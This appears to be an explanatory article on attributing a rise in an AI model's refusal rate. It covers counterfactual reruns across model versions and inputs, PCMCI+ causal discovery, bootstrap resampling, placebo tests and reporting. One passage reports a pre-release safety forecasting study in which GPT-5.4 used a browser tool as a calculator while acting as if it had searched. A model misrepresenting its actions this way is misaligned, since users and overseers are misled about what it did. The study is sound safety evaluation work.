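| Times of the prompt, the retrieval and the reply | Working out what came first |

Timestamps should be finer than the shortest delay of interest. If customers rephrase within a minute of a refusal, recording only the date would lose the order of the two events, so times should be recorded in seconds. The analyst can still group the data into daily steps later, but can't recover finer times from daily totals.

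Many teams probably lack such records in a usable form. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of practical safeguards for machine-learning systems and found that the safeguards rarely connect live monitoring with records of where models and data came from. An engineer who gets an alert about refusals may then have no easy way to look up which index or template the assistant was using.

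### Rerunning old and new inputs

The simplest rerun crosses the two model versions with the two months of inputs. The inputs here are each month's prompts, together with the copies of the index that served them:

| | March's inputs | April's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| March's version | 4.5% | 6.0% |
| April's version | 5.5% | 7.5% |

Two cells repeat what happened in production, so they should match the logged rates of 4.5 and 7.5 percent. The other two never occurred in production. April's inputs would have added 1.5 points under the old version, and the new version would have added 1 point on March's inputs. The remaining half point of the 3-point increase arises only when both change.

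Swapping the prompts and the index separately takes four more runs. Under the old version, April's prompts with March's index give 5.5 percent, and March's prompts with April's index give 5.0 percent. The prompts therefore account for 1 percentage point and the index for half a point. The team can also calculate Shapley shares from all eight runs, without a learned graph or a regression.

Reruns need far less data than daily averages do. Suppose the team sends 10,000 of March's prompts through both versions. The new version refuses 150 that the old one answered and answers 50 that the old one refused. Its refusal rate is therefore 1 percentage point higher, with a standard error of 0.14 points. The 2,000 non-English prompts account for 120 of the new refusals and 20 of the new answers, so the refusal rate on them rises by 5 points, with a standard error of 0.6. Detecting this increased sensitivity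 to language in daily averages would take roughly 390 days of data on each side of the release.

OpenAI has used similar reruns to forecast how a new model will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments. They cut off past conversations after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in those replies as their forecast for the new model.

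Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was for its habit of using the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the source of such errors, they also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The model and conversations then matched production, so any remaining gap pointed to the rerun environment. That environment caused most of the largest errors. Without the mismatch between it and production, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

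The same check applies to the refusal example. If April's version gives 6.8 percent on April's inputs instead of 7.5, the rerun differs from production, perhaps because it leaves out a filter. The 0.7-point gap is larger than the effect of the index, so the team should explain it before interpreting the other cells.

Williams and colleagues also found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models. Updates to the system prompt and other adjustments may explain some of this variation. A rise in refusals in the same month as a new version therefore does not show that the version caused it.

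### What the reruns leave unexplained

The reruns do not show which property of April's prompts matters, such as their language or the products they ask about. To separate the two, the team could translate a sample of April's non-English prompts into English and run April's version of the model on both. If it refuses 18 percent of the originals and 3 percent of the translations, the language is probably responsible. A translation can change more than the language, so someone should read a few of the pairs.

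Old conversations also don't show how customers would react to the new version's replies. A customer who got a refusal from the new version, for example, might have continued differently. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but refusals may be harder to simulate because customers often respond to them directly.

An assistant that uses tools is harder to rerun, since the files and services it consulted may have changed. For OpenAI's internal coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. They asked a model to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated ones. At first, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, close to chance, once the model simulating the tools had the original conversation, a copy of the code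 from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

### Have the customers changed, or the records?

The logged share of non-English prompts can rise without any change in the languages customers use, for example if an updated language detector mislabels short English prompts. Running both versions of the detector on the same prompts would show whether the update caused the rise.

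In October 2026, Leest and colleagues described a more general approach, counterfactual model testing. It estimates how well a model is performing when both the population and the data processing may have changed. The method reproduces each processing fault on older data with known labels, using records that the pipeline kept during the fault:

| Fault | What to log | How to reproduce it on older data |
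|---|---|---|
| Missing field | Whether the field was empty before the pipeline filled it | Blank the field equally often and fill it in the same way |
| Failed lookup | Whether the lookup found a match | Blank all the fields from that table together |
| Stale snapshot | The snapshot's age | Substitute an equally old snapshot |
| Delayed event stream | The length of the delay | Drop the latest events and recompute |
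| Changed mapping | The source value next to the computed one | Apply the new mapping to the old source values |
| Partial workflow update | The workflow version for each record | Assign versions in the new proportions and recompute |

The method then reweights the older records to match the current population, using only variables that the fault could not have affected. Suppose a failed lookup has blanked many customers' account types. Matching on account type would give extra weight to the few March customers who really had none, and they may behave differently from the rest. Matching on country avoids this if country comes from another table.

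Running the model on the altered and reweighted data gives an estimate of its current performance. A second run that leaves out one of the faults shows how much repairing that fault would help. The team would not need labels for the refusal rate, because a refusal is the model's output.

Leest and colleagues tested the method on real datasets with planted faults. When they planted missing values in the data for the model that predicts cancelled music subscriptions, assuming no change gave an average error of 0.112 in the F1 score. The error was 0.095 when they reproduced only the population change, 0.102 when they reproduced only the fault, and 0.068 when they reproduced both. Reproducing both was usually best, but on loan data with missing values, assuming no change gave the smallest error in F1.

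In a twelve-week simulation with five planted faults, a lookup failed for many customers in week 6, yet repairing it would have gained almost nothing. In week 9, correcting a change in monetary units offered by far the largest gain, but without the population weights, the estimate made that repair look slightly harmful. The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled for unknown reasons.

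These tests were easier than a real investigation because the researchers mostly told the method which faults had occurred. When they planted four faults at once and hid some from the method, the estimates got worse as they hid more. They left tests on real incidents to future work.

### Setting up the part that needs discovery

One question in the refusal example still calls for causal discovery, namely why the share of non-English prompts rose. Suppose the team suspects an advertising campaign abroad or a partner site that links to the assistant. The series to explain is now the language mix. A model release does not directly change how advertising attracts customers, so the team can use two years of traffic records even though they span several model versions.

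Six daily series would be a reasonable start: advertising spend abroad, visits from the partner site, the share of new customers, the number of prompts, the language mix, and the refusal rate, since refusals may drive some customers away. Subtracting each weekday's average removes the weekly pattern that all the series probably share.

A maximum lag of 14 days allows for customers who see an advertisement and first write a week later. Advertising may also have an effect on the same day, so PCMCI+ is a better choice than PCMCI. Partial correlation is a sensible first test, or its weighted version if the number of prompts varies a lot from day to day.

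With these choices, there are 6 × 6 × 14 = 504 possible lagged links, of which 70 run from the other five series to language mix. At a 5 percent level, three or four of those 70 would appear significant by chance. Knowledge of the business can reduce the number of tests. If the company sets its advertising budget months ahead, the other series cannot affect it within two weeks, which removes 70 of the 504 links.

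Tigramite accepts such knowledge as a list of link assumptions. The analyst can require a link, or allow it in one direction without requiring it. Leaving a link off the list rules it out, so an analyst who lists only known links will find no others.

Tigramite's documentation describes the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests as the default for PCMCI and PCMCI+, but the functions default to no correction, so the analyst should switch it on explicitly. For a same-day link, the PCMCI+ p-value applies only to whether the link exists, not to its direction.

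It is best to write down all these choices before seeing any results.

### Does the link come back?

Suppose PCMCI+ outputs an arrow from advertising to language mix three days later. Resampling shows how much that result depends on the particular days in the log. The analyst builds a new log of the same length by drawing days at random, with replacement, from the original, then runs PCMCI+ on it. After repeating this many times, the analyst counts how often the arrow appears.

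Shuffling the days would destroy the lags, so Debeire, Gerhardus and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrap aggregation and confidence measures to improve time series causal discovery*, keep each time step's earlier values attached to it. In simulations, they compared how often a link appeared in resamples with how often PCMCI+ found it in fresh data from the same system. The two rates differed by just under 3 percentage points on average, and by about 7 points for same-step links. They recommend at least 100 resamples. A majority vote across the resampled graphs was also more accurate than a single run of PCMCI+, especially with short series and strong carry-over.

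Their method draws one time step at a time, so it does not preserve the resemblance between neighbouring days. Drawing whole weeks does, provided each day keeps its own earlier values. Results can depend heavily on the block length, according to the RDocumentation page for a package that chooses it, so the analyst should try several lengths. Two years contain 104 weeks, but March and April contain fewer than nine, too few for this check to be useful.

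A graph can be unstable under resampling. *CoLaDAG* (2026), a study of gut bacteria in 12 mice, began with a graph of 284 links. When the researchers resampled whole mice and ran a shortened version of their method, the graphs had 603 links on average. Half of the original links appeared in at most 45 percent of the resamples.

The return rate is not the probability that a link is real. In a simple test at the 5 percent level, a link with an original p-value of 0.05 returns in about half of the resamples, and one with a p-value of 0.01 returns in about 73 percent. This happens even if the link arose by chance, because the resamples reproduce coincidences in the original log. If two unrelated series both stepped up in April, they will also step up together in the resamples, and the false link will keep returning.

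Resampled results still need to be corrected for the number of links tested. *Conditioning-Depth Diagnostics for Hidden Memory in Temporal Causal Discovery* (2026) used 200 block resamples for each of a set of biological recordings, and no change in an individual link survived correction for multiple tests.

Leaving out one stretch of the log at a time can reveal that a causal link depends on a single episode. In *VCDF*, Yu, Guo and Luk (2026) divide a series into blocks, typically five to ten, and rerun the algorithm without each block in turn. For PCMCI, they kept a link only if its sign matched the original in at least 70 percent of runs and its strength varied by no more than 40 percent of the original estimate. In simulations with 15 series, this raised PCMCI's F-score by only 0.02 to 0.04 when they ignored the exact lags.

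Yu and colleagues note that an unstable link may also reflect a real change in the system. If the link from advertising disappears only when the analyst leaves out April, most of the evidence for it in the two years of data comes from the April shift.

The analyst should also vary the settings, for example with maximum lags of 7 and 21 days, a second independence test, and stricter and looser selection thresholds. The report should state how many of these runs contain the arrow, because choosing the run with the most plausible graph would hide how much the result depends on the settings.

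### Irrelevant inputs and planted changes

The team can check for false arrows by including an input that it knows to be irrelevant. In an analysis of the refusal rate, this could be prompt length, if rerunning the prompts with added filler leaves refusals unchanged. If the analysis then draws an arrow from prompt length to refusals, that arrow is almost certainly false, and the other arrows deserve less trust.

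For the language question, the analyst can simulate placebo series that have no connection with the real ones but behave like the suspected cause. Their values should carry over from day to day as advertising spend does, and rise in the same weeks, since a shared rise alone can produce a false arrow. Pure noise would get a false arrow only about 5 percent of the time at any one lag, which could make the method look more reliable than it is.

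If several of 20 such placebos get an arrow to language mix, the arrow from advertising is weak evidence of an effect. Even if none does, the true rate of false arrows could be as high as 14 percent.

Planting a known effect tests whether the analysis misses real links. The analyst can make the recorded language mix depend slightly on one of the placebos, with a lag of three days, and see whether PCMCI+ finds the link. Repeating this with different strengths gives the smallest effect that the analysis detects reliably. If a smaller effect of advertising could explain the whole rise, a missing arrow from advertising is no evidence that advertising didn't cause it.

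A planted change in the live system is a harder test, because the data contain whatever unrecorded causes affect the real assistant. On randomly chosen days, a colleague could switch the assistant to a copy of the index ten days older than usual, without telling the analyst which days. Refusals would rise by half a point on those days. With half a point of daily noise, and after adjusting for language mix, about a month split evenly between the two indexes would usually be enough to detect the effect. The test would cause some unnecessary refusals, so replaying recorded traffic may be preferable if the team can reproduce production closely.

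For advertising, a live experiment would both test the method and answer the original question. If the company paused the campaign in randomly chosen weeks, the team could see whether the language mix changed. This would also separate the effect of advertising from that of visits through the partner site, even if the two had always risen together.

### When to distrust an attribution, and how to report one

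Some warning signs are visible without repeating the analysis:

- The shares have no margins of error, and their only support is that they add up to 100 percent, as Shapley shares always do.
- The same method finds large, opposing contributions between February and March, when nothing much changed.
- Moving the start of the comparison by a week changes which input has the largest share.
- Most of the drift goes to a changed mechanism, but nobody can find a release, a configuration change or an outside event to match it.
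- An arrow contradicts the pipeline, for example by running from today's refusals to the date of the last rebuild.
- The report blames one input and does not mention others that moved with it.

A good report keeps the results of the reruns apart from those of causal discovery, since they depend on different assumptions. For the invented case, it might read:

> The average refusal rate rose from 4.5 percent in March to 7.5 percent in April. The team reran 10,000 prompts from each month through both model versions, with both months' indexes. On March's inputs, the new version adds 1.0 percentage point (margin of error 0.3). Under the old version, April's prompts add 1.0 point (0.6) and the older index adds 0.5 (0.3). A further 0.5 (0.4) appears only when the new version handles April's prompts. Reruns of each month's own version and inputs matched production to within 0.2 points. The main difference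 in April's prompts is that more of them are not in English. Advertising abroad, visits from a partner site, or both probably caused this increase, but the two rose together and the team could not separate their effects. The team reached this conclusion by running PCMCI+ on two years of daily data, assuming that the log contains every common cause of these series and that the same links held throughout. A link from at least one of the two inputs appeared in 88 percent of 200 block resamples, and 1 of 20 placebo series produced a similar link. The reruns cover single replies, so they leave out customers' reactions to refusals. Pausing the advertising in randomly chosen weeks would separate its effect from that of the partner site.
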